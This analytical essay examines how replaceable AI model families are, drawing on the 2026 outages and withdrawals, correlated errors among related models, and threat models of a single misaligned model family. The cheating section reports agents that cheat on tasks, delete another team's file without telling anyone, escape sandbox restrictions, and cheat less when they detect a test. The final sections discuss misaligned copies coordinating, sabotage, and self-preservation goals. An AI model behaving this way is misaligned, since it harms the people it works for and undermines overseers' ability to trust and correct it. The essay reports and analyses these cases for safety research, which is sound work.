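How much users lose when a model family is withdrawn depends on substitutability, which is how quickly and completely they can replace it with another model. The family's footprint doesn't measure this. If users could switch at once and lose nothing, the family's share of their work would overstate how much they depend on it.

Suppose Family A, which does 300 of the invented bank's tasks a day, is unavailable for ten days. If the bank moves to Family B after one day, and B does the work 95% as well, the bank loses 300 tasks on the first day and the equivalent of 15 on each of the other nine, for a total of 435. If the move takes more than ten days, the bank loses 3,000. A's footprint is the same in both cases, but the loss is about seven times as large in the second.

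Market shares can't distinguish these cases because they describe times when the model was available. The best evidence comes from times when a model became unavailable, which happened several times in 2026.

### A version, a family or a data centre

The cost of a withdrawal depends partly on what else disappears at the same time.

| What users lose | What they can still use | Case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
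| One version | Other versions from the same developer, and other families | Claude Fable 5, in June |
| A whole family | Other families | One company's Claude accounts, in April |
| A data centre or cloud under several families | Models that run elsewhere | The Memphis computing centre, in September |

Losing one version is usually the easiest to handle, since the customer keeps the same contract, tools and passwords and only changes the model's name in a setting. Losing a family can mean a new contract, new security checks and rewritten instructions. According to Tom's Hardware, a company complained in April that Anthropic had shut down its entire organisation, with more than 60 accounts, without explanation. GPT and Gemini were still working, but a firm that had built its daily work around Claude couldn't switch to them just by changing a setting.

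A customer that uses models from two developers can still lose service if both models depend on the same infrastructure. For example, a bank with contracts for both Claude and GPT has a backup if either developer has a problem, but not if both models run in the same building and it loses power.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

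At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported soon after midnight that they were already off. Opus 4.8, the strongest remaining Claude model, stayed available.

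The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. But if the finding is right, the ability that worried the government was also easy to replace, so withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers.

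The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1 with a stricter filter. When the filter blocks a request, the software sends it to Opus 4.8 instead, so Opus handles some requests meant for Fable even when Fable is available.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. One government can therefore restrict the newest versions of two model families at about the same time, which would leave most customers with older versions of both.

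### What Fable's users did instead

The suspension created a natural experiment, because it took a model away from people who hadn't chosen to give it up. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers on GitHub who used Fable during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but not Fable. Hua identified the model from Claude Code's co-author line.

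The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same dates. If the share of pull requests that projects accepted fell by 3 percentage points among Fable's users during the suspension and by 2 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect of losing Fable would be a 1-point drop. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. The main assumption is that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension.

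Fable's users switched almost immediately. While it was available, 82.3% of their Claude pull requests named Fable. During the suspension, that share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus had scored 10.8 points lower than Fable on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill, but the switch hardly affected how often projects accepted their pull requests. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Because people used Fable for only some of their work, Hua also estimated the effect for each pull request that used it, which was 2.7 points (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

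After Fable returned, only 26.9% of the group's Claude pull requests named it. Many users may have decided they could manage without it, but price probably mattered as well. Subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on Fable until July 7, and after that they had to pay for it with separate credits. Anthropic had also released another model, Sonnet 5, the day before Fable came back.

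These results are weak evidence about dependence on a model family. The programmers had used Fable for only three days, too short to build a business process around it or forget how they had worked before. Most of the replacements that Hua could see were also Claude models. The study therefore shows that people could give up a new version of Claude, but not what would have happened if every Claude model had been withdrawn.

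The study would also have missed many moves to other families. The 74.6% is a share of pull requests with a Claude co-author line, so a programmer who moved to OpenAI's Codex would drop out of the calculation. Of the 253 members of the group who opened any pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one with a Claude line. Whichever tools they used, the group's total output didn't fall, averaging 4.8 pull requests per person per day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

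Merging is also an easy standard to meet. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account. The group's merge rate was above 90% in every period, so a better model had little room to raise it. A merge shows that the author considered the work finished, but a worse model might have taken longer to reach that point or produced code that needed more repairs later.

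Hua partly answers the objection about the short trial by looking at five ordinary upgrades, such as the move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Among 1,208 programmers who switched, many of whom had presumably used the older version for weeks, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Hua suspects that the older model can already do most of the tasks people give to coding agents. If so, one version can easily replace another for everyday work, but there may be no substitute for the newest model on the few tasks that only it can do.

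### Trading programs during outages

Service outages are much shorter than the Fable suspension, but they happen often enough to study in large numbers. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu compared the outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when people release new automated trading programs and when existing ones trade. Wu could therefore test separately whether AI outages interrupt building software and whether they interrupt running it.

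Wu tracked 8,997 Ethereum addresses whose owners profit from tactics such as arbitrage (buying something on one exchange and selling it for more on another). The table shows how many of these addresses released a new trading program after an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, compared with the normal number.

| Day | Releases compared with normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
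| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

About a third fewer addresses than usual released new programs on the day of the disruption. Releases seem to have recovered on the third day after it, which suggests that the outage delayed some of the work rather than cancelled it. However, the estimate for that day is also consistent with no change. Over the four days, the total was about 15% below normal. The same people's releases of programs unrelated to trading hardly changed, so a general slowdown on Ethereum is an unlikely explanation.

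The programs already in use kept trading. During outages at any of the AI developers in the registry, arbitrage ran at 0.99 times its normal rate, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.02. But liquidations, in which a program repays part of a risky loan and takes the borrower's collateral at a discount, fell to between 22% and 51% of normal, depending on which days Wu used for comparison. Wu doesn't explain the fall, but its timing didn't consistently match the outages, and liquidations depend on price movements that push loans into trouble.

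Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a successful trading program selects its trades within milliseconds. A request to a large language model usually takes several seconds, so these traders could hardly have used one during a trade. The result shows that they rely on AI when developing software. It isn't evidence that other industries would keep running, because many other products send a request to a model each time somebody uses them.

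An outage of Family A would affect the invented organisations differently. The bank's payment routine, which A repaired in March, would run that night as usual, but new repairs would have to wait. The grid operator's fault-code program would stop returning answers, and the engineer would have to use a manual. The ministry's "Summarise" button would fail on long letters until the subcontractor pointed its "long-docs" alias at another model. The switch might take a few minutes, and the civil servant might never know about it. The subcontractor, which the ministry has never dealt with, therefore partly determines how much the ministry depends on A.

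Workers' own skills can also reduce the effect of an outage. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. That is reassuring about short outages, but it doesn't show what would happen to workers who had never done the job without AI.

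Fable's users seem to have replaced their model without a pause, while the traders slowed down even though other AI services were usually working. One possible reason is that people don't know how long an outage will last, and if the service may return in an hour, waiting is easier than setting up another tool. The studies also measure different things in different groups, so the contrast is only suggestive.

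### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok fail together

On September 3, 2026, several leading AI services had problems at the same time. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*.

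| Service | Problems began | Problems ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:00 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |

For at least 34 minutes, customers of all three developers could have had trouble. Some people also reported problems with Gemini, but Google didn't acknowledge any. CircleID points out that simultaneous but separate failures can disrupt a company as much as a shared one if its backup plan is to switch between a few outside providers.

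Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but a link between Claude and Grok is plausible because SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also rents computers to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May to use all the computing capacity at one of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of a second data centre. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic didn't say whose infrastructure had failed.

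Wu's registry helps to judge how surprising the timing was. It lists 303 disruptions of between one and 24 hours in Anthropic's services for developers over 666 days, or about one every two days. If they started at random times, the chance of one starting within seven minutes of Grok's failure would be

303 / (666 × 24) × (14/60) ≈ 0.4%

This supports a link, although people tend to notice coincidences only after they happen, and outages may be more common during busy hours. The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker because its problems began more than an hour after the others', and OpenAI gave its own specific cause. ITPro reported that some users suggested people had moved from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but that is speculation.

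Disruptions to Claude and GPT should overlap fairly often even without a shared cause. Disruptions in the same group lasted about 838 hours for Anthropic and 887 hours for OpenAI, each a little over 5% of the 22-month period. If they were independent, they would overlap for about 46 hours. Most of those hours would involve only some of the companies' services, so an overlap wouldn't mean that both families were completely unavailable.

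Failures in shared cloud services that AI developers depended on accounted for 27% of the disruptions in the registry with a stated cause, more than any other cause. But 95% of the status reports gave no cause, so a customer who wanted to choose two model families that rarely fail together would have very little information to go on.

The owner of a data centre could also deliberately withdraw its capacity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes a statement that SpaceX, which develops competing models, may take back the capacity it provides if Anthropic's AI engages "in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumes that Elon Musk would decide what qualifies. Anthropic has other suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing the Memphis data centre would probably reduce the supply of Claude without ending it.

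### OpenAI drops Cursor

Developers can also cut off a single large customer. On August 28, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with GPT models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed November 12 as the final day. OpenAI said that, given its experience with Musk's other companies, it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service.

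Cursor had 76 days' notice before it lost access to OpenAI's existing models, while Fable's users had had none. But OpenAI refused to supply Cursor with new models in the meantime. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. He had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor did have alternatives. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext.

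IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI through their own API accounts. GPT could therefore keep much of its footprint in Cursor after the contract ended. A researcher who counted only Cursor's payments to OpenAI would wrongly conclude that the work had moved to other models.

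### Weaker hold and cheaper shutdown

Easy replacement reduces a model's hold on its users, because they don't have to keep a model they distrust just to avoid stopping work. It also makes it cheaper for a developer or government to shut the model down. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that a model is misaligned and will cause harm H if it keeps running, while withdrawing it would cost C. If they compare only expected costs, they should withdraw it when

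p × H > C, or p > C/H

If a misaligned model would cause $10 billion in harm and withdrawing it would cost $1 billion, withdrawal is justified once the estimated probability of misalignment exceeds 10%. If good substitutes reduce the cost to $50 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Early evidence of misalignment will probably be ambiguous, so a lower threshold could allow withdrawal before there is proof.

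The Fable suspension shows that a developer can switch off a widely available model within hours if it controls access, as Anthropic did. Open models are useful substitutes for customers who lose Claude or GPT, but they are the hardest to withdraw. Moonshot couldn't switch off Kimi K2.5 this way, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

Switching off a model leaves its code in place, including any weakness it planted, and programmers seldom remove that code soon afterwards. Hua found that programmers reverted only 0.3% of the group's merged pull requests within 30 days, and the rate was the same for work that named Fable and work that named Opus 4.8.

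A quick replacement may also have the same problem as the original. Most of Fable's visible work moved to another Claude model. That would have been a good response to an outage, but perhaps a poor one to misalignment if both models had learned the same unintended goal. Moving to another family might be safer, but it would usually take longer.

Changing families would also be much harder for everyone at once than for one customer. If Claude disappeared and all its work for Ramp's customers moved to GPT, OpenAI would need to process 2.6 times as many tokens for them as it did in October. It might not have enough computers, and it could use Anthropic's idle ones only by renting them and installing its own models. In June, by contrast, Anthropic could presumably use the computers that had been running Fable to run more copies of Opus.

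Withdrawing a model probably also gets harder the longer it has been in use. Fable had been available for three days when it was withdrawn, while Claude had been part of the Pentagon's classified systems for about a year when the order came to remove it. Removing Claude took about seven months. A developer or government that suspects a serious fault in a new model therefore has a reason to act early, before customers build it into systems that are hard to change.

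## Whether models of one family behave alike

The protection customers get from switching models depends on how alike the models are. The meaning of a footprint also depends on this, because a footprint adds together the work of every model in a family. If those models fail on different occasions, the total measures how much business one supplier has, but not how much work is exposed to one fault.

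Suppose the bank, the ministry and the grid operator each use a model with a 1% chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, all three organisations have one on the same day about once in a million days. If a single cause produces every error, this happens about once in a hundred days. The rate for real models is somewhere in between, and depends partly on how closely the models are related. Identical copies have the same weights, siblings are different models in one family, such as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and rivals come from different developers.

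### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises the best-known result about it, from a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate one available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that both firms may sensibly choose the shared algorithm even though they would hire better people, on average, if both used their own.

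A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms are hiring from three candidates: Ana, who is worth 10 to the firm that hires her, Ben, who is worth 5, and Cy, who is worth 0. A good ranking is Ana, Ben, Cy, and a faulty one puts Ana last. Each firm's own algorithm is faulty 20% of the time, independently of the other's, while the shared algorithm is faulty 6% of the time.

If both firms use their own algorithms, Ana stays jobless only when both are faulty, which happens 4% of the time (20% × 20%). If both use the shared one, she stays jobless 6% of the time, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

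| | The other firm uses its own | The other firm uses the shared one |
|---|---|---|
| A firm uses its own algorithm | 7.30 | 7.09 |
| A firm uses the shared algorithm | 7.79 | 7.20 |

Each firm gains by using the shared algorithm, whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 7.20 instead of 7.30. The loss is small, and it would disappear if the shared algorithm were faulty less than 4% of the time. But it means banks could each pick the best coding model for themselves and be worse off as a group.

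### Why related models might share mistakes

A 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that AI systems built from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, tend to fail the same people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold write in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) that the 2022 results support the hypothesis.

Cohen and colleagues distinguish mistakes that come from the training data from mistakes that come from randomness in the training process. Suppose one bank customer in 1,000 has an unusual kind of income, and a developer trains a lending model on 1,000 customers chosen at random. The chance that the data include nobody with that kind of income is

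0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

In that case, the developer could train ten models on the same data and all ten might turn down the same reliable borrower. More data would help, since with 5,000 customers the chance falls to 0.7%. Retraining helps much more with mistakes that come from randomness in training. If each training run has an independent 10% chance of getting a customer wrong, three runs will all get that customer wrong only 0.1% of the time.

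Models in the same family often share data and training methods, so the hypothesis implies that they share more mistakes than models from different developers do. But models from different developers are also trained on much of the same public internet, so there is no reason to expect their mistakes to be independent either.

### The case for monoculture

Critics of monoculture worry that if every firm hires with the same algorithm, a person it ranks badly won't find work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan think this worry is mostly mistaken. Once a firm has hired its favourite candidate, the next firm has to take somebody else, so the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs. With three candidates and two jobs, a given candidate ends up jobless in 2 of 6 possible cases if the firms share a random ranking, and in 12 of 36 if each firm has its own, so the chance is one in three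 either way.

They take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. But firms did best with a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. In another simulation, a single algorithm that always picked the option that looked best could give up on a good one after early bad luck, while several separate algorithms gave it more chances. They also cite a result that when firms can freely choose between shared and independent algorithms, the overall outcome is at least half as good as the best possible one.

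This defence is less reassuring about banks and ministries that share a language model, because it relies heavily on the fact that two firms can't hire the same person. Nothing similar prevents the same bug from appearing in every bank's payment code. Hedden and Raghavan leave fields with a different structure, such as medicine and criminal justice, to later research, and they note that the crop comparison has a counterpart in computer security. The benefit of averaging also depends on having different estimates. Combining answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini might provide some of that benefit, but combining a thousand answers from the same Claude model would provide much less.

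### Choosing the same wrong answer

The largest measurement of shared mistakes is in Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. They then estimated how this agreement changed when the models had something in common.

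| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Added by a shared company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |
| Added when both models are much more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

"Much more accurate" here means one standard deviation above the average, which roughly a sixth of models would exceed if their scores followed a bell curve. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than a shared company. On Hugging Face, a shared company and a shared architecture together added about 14 points to agreement, nearly three times as much as high accuracy. Both effects are smaller than the baseline agreement. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong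 answer about 60% of the time.

Models from different companies may be related. When a Google model called text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same answer 99.9% of the time, so a buyer who picked these two for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The same study used a hiring test to compare copies of one model, models from the same family and models from different families more directly. Twenty models scored 60 résumés for a set of job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms use one model and one job description, they all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. If 20 firms ranked people independently and at random, only 0.75^20, or 0.3%, would get no interview. With 20 different models,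 about 20% got no interview, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

Firms excluded somewhat more people when they all used models from the same company than when they used a random mix. The difference was fairly small compared with the effect of using a single model everywhere, so in this test, models from the same company behaved much more like models from different companies than like identical copies. The coding experiments point the same way, since changing vendors reduced shared failures only slightly.

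Models from one family may still be unreliable at marking each other's answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, weaker models got inflated scores, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. The inflation tended to be larger for models from the same company as the marking model. This lends some support to the worry about using one family to write and review the same code, although answering test questions is very different from reviewing software.

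### Three models forecast the same events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, concludes that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro make such similar forecasting errors that they amount to "a single oracle with noise". Each model gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly.

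The correlations don't support such a strong conclusion, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. Imagine two people who know nothing about the events and make completely unrelated guesses, spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's guesses have a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625. The correlation between their errors is then

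r = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

That is slightly higher than the models' average, even though the two people have nothing in common except the questions. This calculation shows that a high r is weak evidence of shared reasoning. It can't show how much the models really overlapped, because they did know something about the events.

All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. Spiro also found that the models' errors varied by topic in much the same way as human forecasters' errors had before ChatGPT existed. The models may have learned those habits from human writing, although the comparison covers only five topics. The study included only one model from each family, so it provides no evidence about whether models of the same family behave alike.

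### How much agreement is too much?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that measurements like these depend heavily on choices the researcher makes. The criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Garg worked on the leaderboard study and Raghavan on the 2021 hiring model. One such choice is the baseline, meaning how often unrelated models would agree. A simple baseline uses only the models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

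expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions, half easy and half hard, and each gets 70% right. The simple baseline for how often both are right or both are wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, but this ignores the difference in difficulty.

| Questions | Each model is right | Agreement if the models are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy ones | 90% | 82% |
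| 50 hard ones | 50% | 50% |
| All 100 | 70% | 66% |

If the two models agree on 66 questions, the simple baseline makes their agreement look 8 points too high, while a baseline that accounts for question difficulty shows no excess. The apparent excess also depends on which questions the researcher uses. With only the easy ones, the simple baseline would have been 82%, and the apparent excess would have disappeared without any change in the models.

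When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in data from the same two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But researchers have to infer how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong. If both models in the example miss a question that no other model has tried, researchers can't tell whether the question is hard or the two models share a weakness.

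Resemblance within a family is easy to miss. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' mistakes seemed almost unrelated. When they added models from other companies, the resemblance among OpenAI's models reappeared, because some questions that had looked hard turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models also formed groups that seemed to match their contributors, families or development methods better than their skills. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on the leaderboard, but they can't determine whether it exists on HELM.

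For a bank that keeps a second model as a backup, how often the two models fail together matters more than why. Hard cases make even unrelated models fail together more often than their accuracies suggest, as in code review. Here they did so on 13% of the questions, instead of the expected 9%. The bank needs to know the cause when it looks for a remedy, because switching to another family helps with a weakness shared within one family but not with questions that are hard for every model.

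### AI traders and false news

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), Ross, So and colleagues tested whether more capable models also act more alike. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the market price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left.

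Among the 21 possible pairs, more capable models had more strongly correlated leftover behaviour (p = 0.001 on one measure of capability). Having the same provider made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.39). This is weak evidence that families don't matter, because seven models provide few pairs from the same provider, and the much larger leaderboard study did find an effect of sharing a company. The leftover behaviour could also include a sensible response to a recent trend, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

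Correlation of this kind limits how much a larger group can help. If N models each have leftover behaviour with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term of the variance but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation ρ of about 0.48. The average of ten such models would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent, and the average of a thousand would still have a variance of about 0.010.

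They also ran a market simulation in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When the true value rose from 100 to 120, the comments implied that it was still below 100, so traders who believed them sold when they should have bought. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value reached five to seven times the baseline.

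With harmless comments, every trade by the AI models pushed the price in the right direction. With false comments, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for a Gemini Flash model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two Claude models differed from each other almost as much as Haiku differed from Gemini. Each market contained only one AI model, so the simulation didn't test whether mixing families would help. It probably wouldn't have helped much, since the same false comments misled both Claude models and the Gemini model.

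### Siblings that cheat at different rates

Tests of cheating show how much behaviour can vary within a family. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios with repeated runs. In one, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

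| Family | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| GPT | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude | Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude | Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |

The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal, and the Claude figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Neon's rate is much closer to the rates of the GPT and Claude models than to the rate of the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with Neon would stay in the same family but get a model that cheated about one-eighth as often in these tests.

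The two Claude models look identical here, but they differed on another test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development. Peralice, who posts on the forum LessWrong, calls the work very tentative. In one test environment, adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A customer therefore can't assume that a safety test of one release will be as informative about the next.

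Three GPT models behaved more consistently in cybersecurity tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which models sometimes broke the rules to reach a goal. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.5 cheated 11.4% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and GPT-5.4 14.1%, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The differences among the GPT models are small enough to be due to chance. AISI warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

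The families also tended to cheat in different ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Claude models got around their test environment's restrictions. AISI attributes cheating partly to capability and partly to specific training techniques. This could explain why models in a family behave alike while their developer keeps the same training methods and differ when it changes them.

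Cheating rates don't show whether two models cheat on the same occasions. If Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated independently, both would cheat in about 5% of matching runs (8.0% × 62.8%). If Neon cheated only where Flash did, both would cheat in 8%. Two models of one family can therefore share a weakness despite very different rates, and equal rates don't mean that they share one.

### Shared mistakes and shared goals

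For a fault stored in a model's weights, the most relevant footprint is that of one release and its fine-tuned versions. In the invented economy, that footprint is 13% of all work for Family A, compared with 20% for the whole family. Identical copies can give different answers because they receive different requests and usually generate their words partly at random. But that randomness may provide little protection. Kim and colleagues cite research in which one model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and changing the randomness settings or the instructions didn't fix this.

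Including the work done by a family's other models probably overstates how much work one such fault would affect, since models in the same family share only somewhat more mistakes than models from different families do. But for mistakes that most strong models make, counting even the whole family's work gives too low a figure. For example, a bank could replace Claude with GPT and still have a model that treats the same false news as true.

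All these studies measure answers or conduct, and none tests whether two models have the same goal. Two models can choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading, even if their goals differ. Two models from the same family could also share an unintended goal and still get different test scores, especially if one is better at recognising when it is being tested.

Cheating comes closest to evidence about a model's goals, but the goal of the agent that deleted another team's file might have been to finish the task, please its user or get a high score. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This suggests that cheating can be a sign of wider misalignment, but it doesn't suggest that two models that cheat have the same goals.

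The case for shared goals is strongest for identical copies, because whatever in the weights produces a goal is present in every copy. But a goal such as "keep myself running" could set copies against each other if each took "myself" to mean only that copy. Different models in one family may inherit a goal through common weights or training data, as they can inherit a preference for owls, but changes in the developer's training may also remove it. The idea that models from rival developers share a goal is mostly speculation. Testing these possibilities would require looking for the same unintended goal in several releases of one family and in rival developers' models, which no published study appears to have done.

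## Whether footprint or total adoption matters more for a misaligned system

The arguments about whether footprint or total adoption matters more are still theoretical, but the answer affects whether regulators should try to divide AI work among more suppliers.

The case for footprint has four steps.

1. A model that can already act inside an organisation has more power over it than an outsider has.
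2. Copies of one model share any misaligned goal that its weights contain.
3. Those copies can act together more easily than models from rival developers can.
4. The reach of the largest family is therefore the most that a single misaligned system could hold.

Wei Dai made a short version of this argument in a comment on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on how AI could go wrong. Dai imagined countries that let one AI run their whole economy because copies of one system avoid the coordination costs that people have. The AI eventually gains a decisive advantage and turns on humanity. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a related point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. He counts a million copies as one mind, and that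 assumption most needs support.

### Access, shared goals and coordination

How much power a model gains from access depends on supervision. In its February 2026 risk report, which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review everything they produce. At the other extreme, where models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight, much as senior employees do, it considers such harm highly plausible, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. This is a reason to look at the acting footprint.

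Customers also grant permissions separately. In the invented economy, Family A does 80 tasks a day without approval at the bank and 10 at the grid operator, but the copies at the bank have no authority over the grid, so no single copy can do all 90. If a misaligned system aimed to damage many organisations at once, each copy could act where it already worked. But the separate permissions would be a serious obstacle if its plan needed one organisation's money and another's equipment.

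Even copies with identical weights might not all act on a shared goal. Anthropic distinguishes a coherent misaligned goal, which would guide a model across many kinds of work, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in a narrow set of situations. If an unintended goal affected only 1% of Family A's 600 daily tasks, 0.2% of the economy's work would be misaligned, compared with 20% if it affected all of them.

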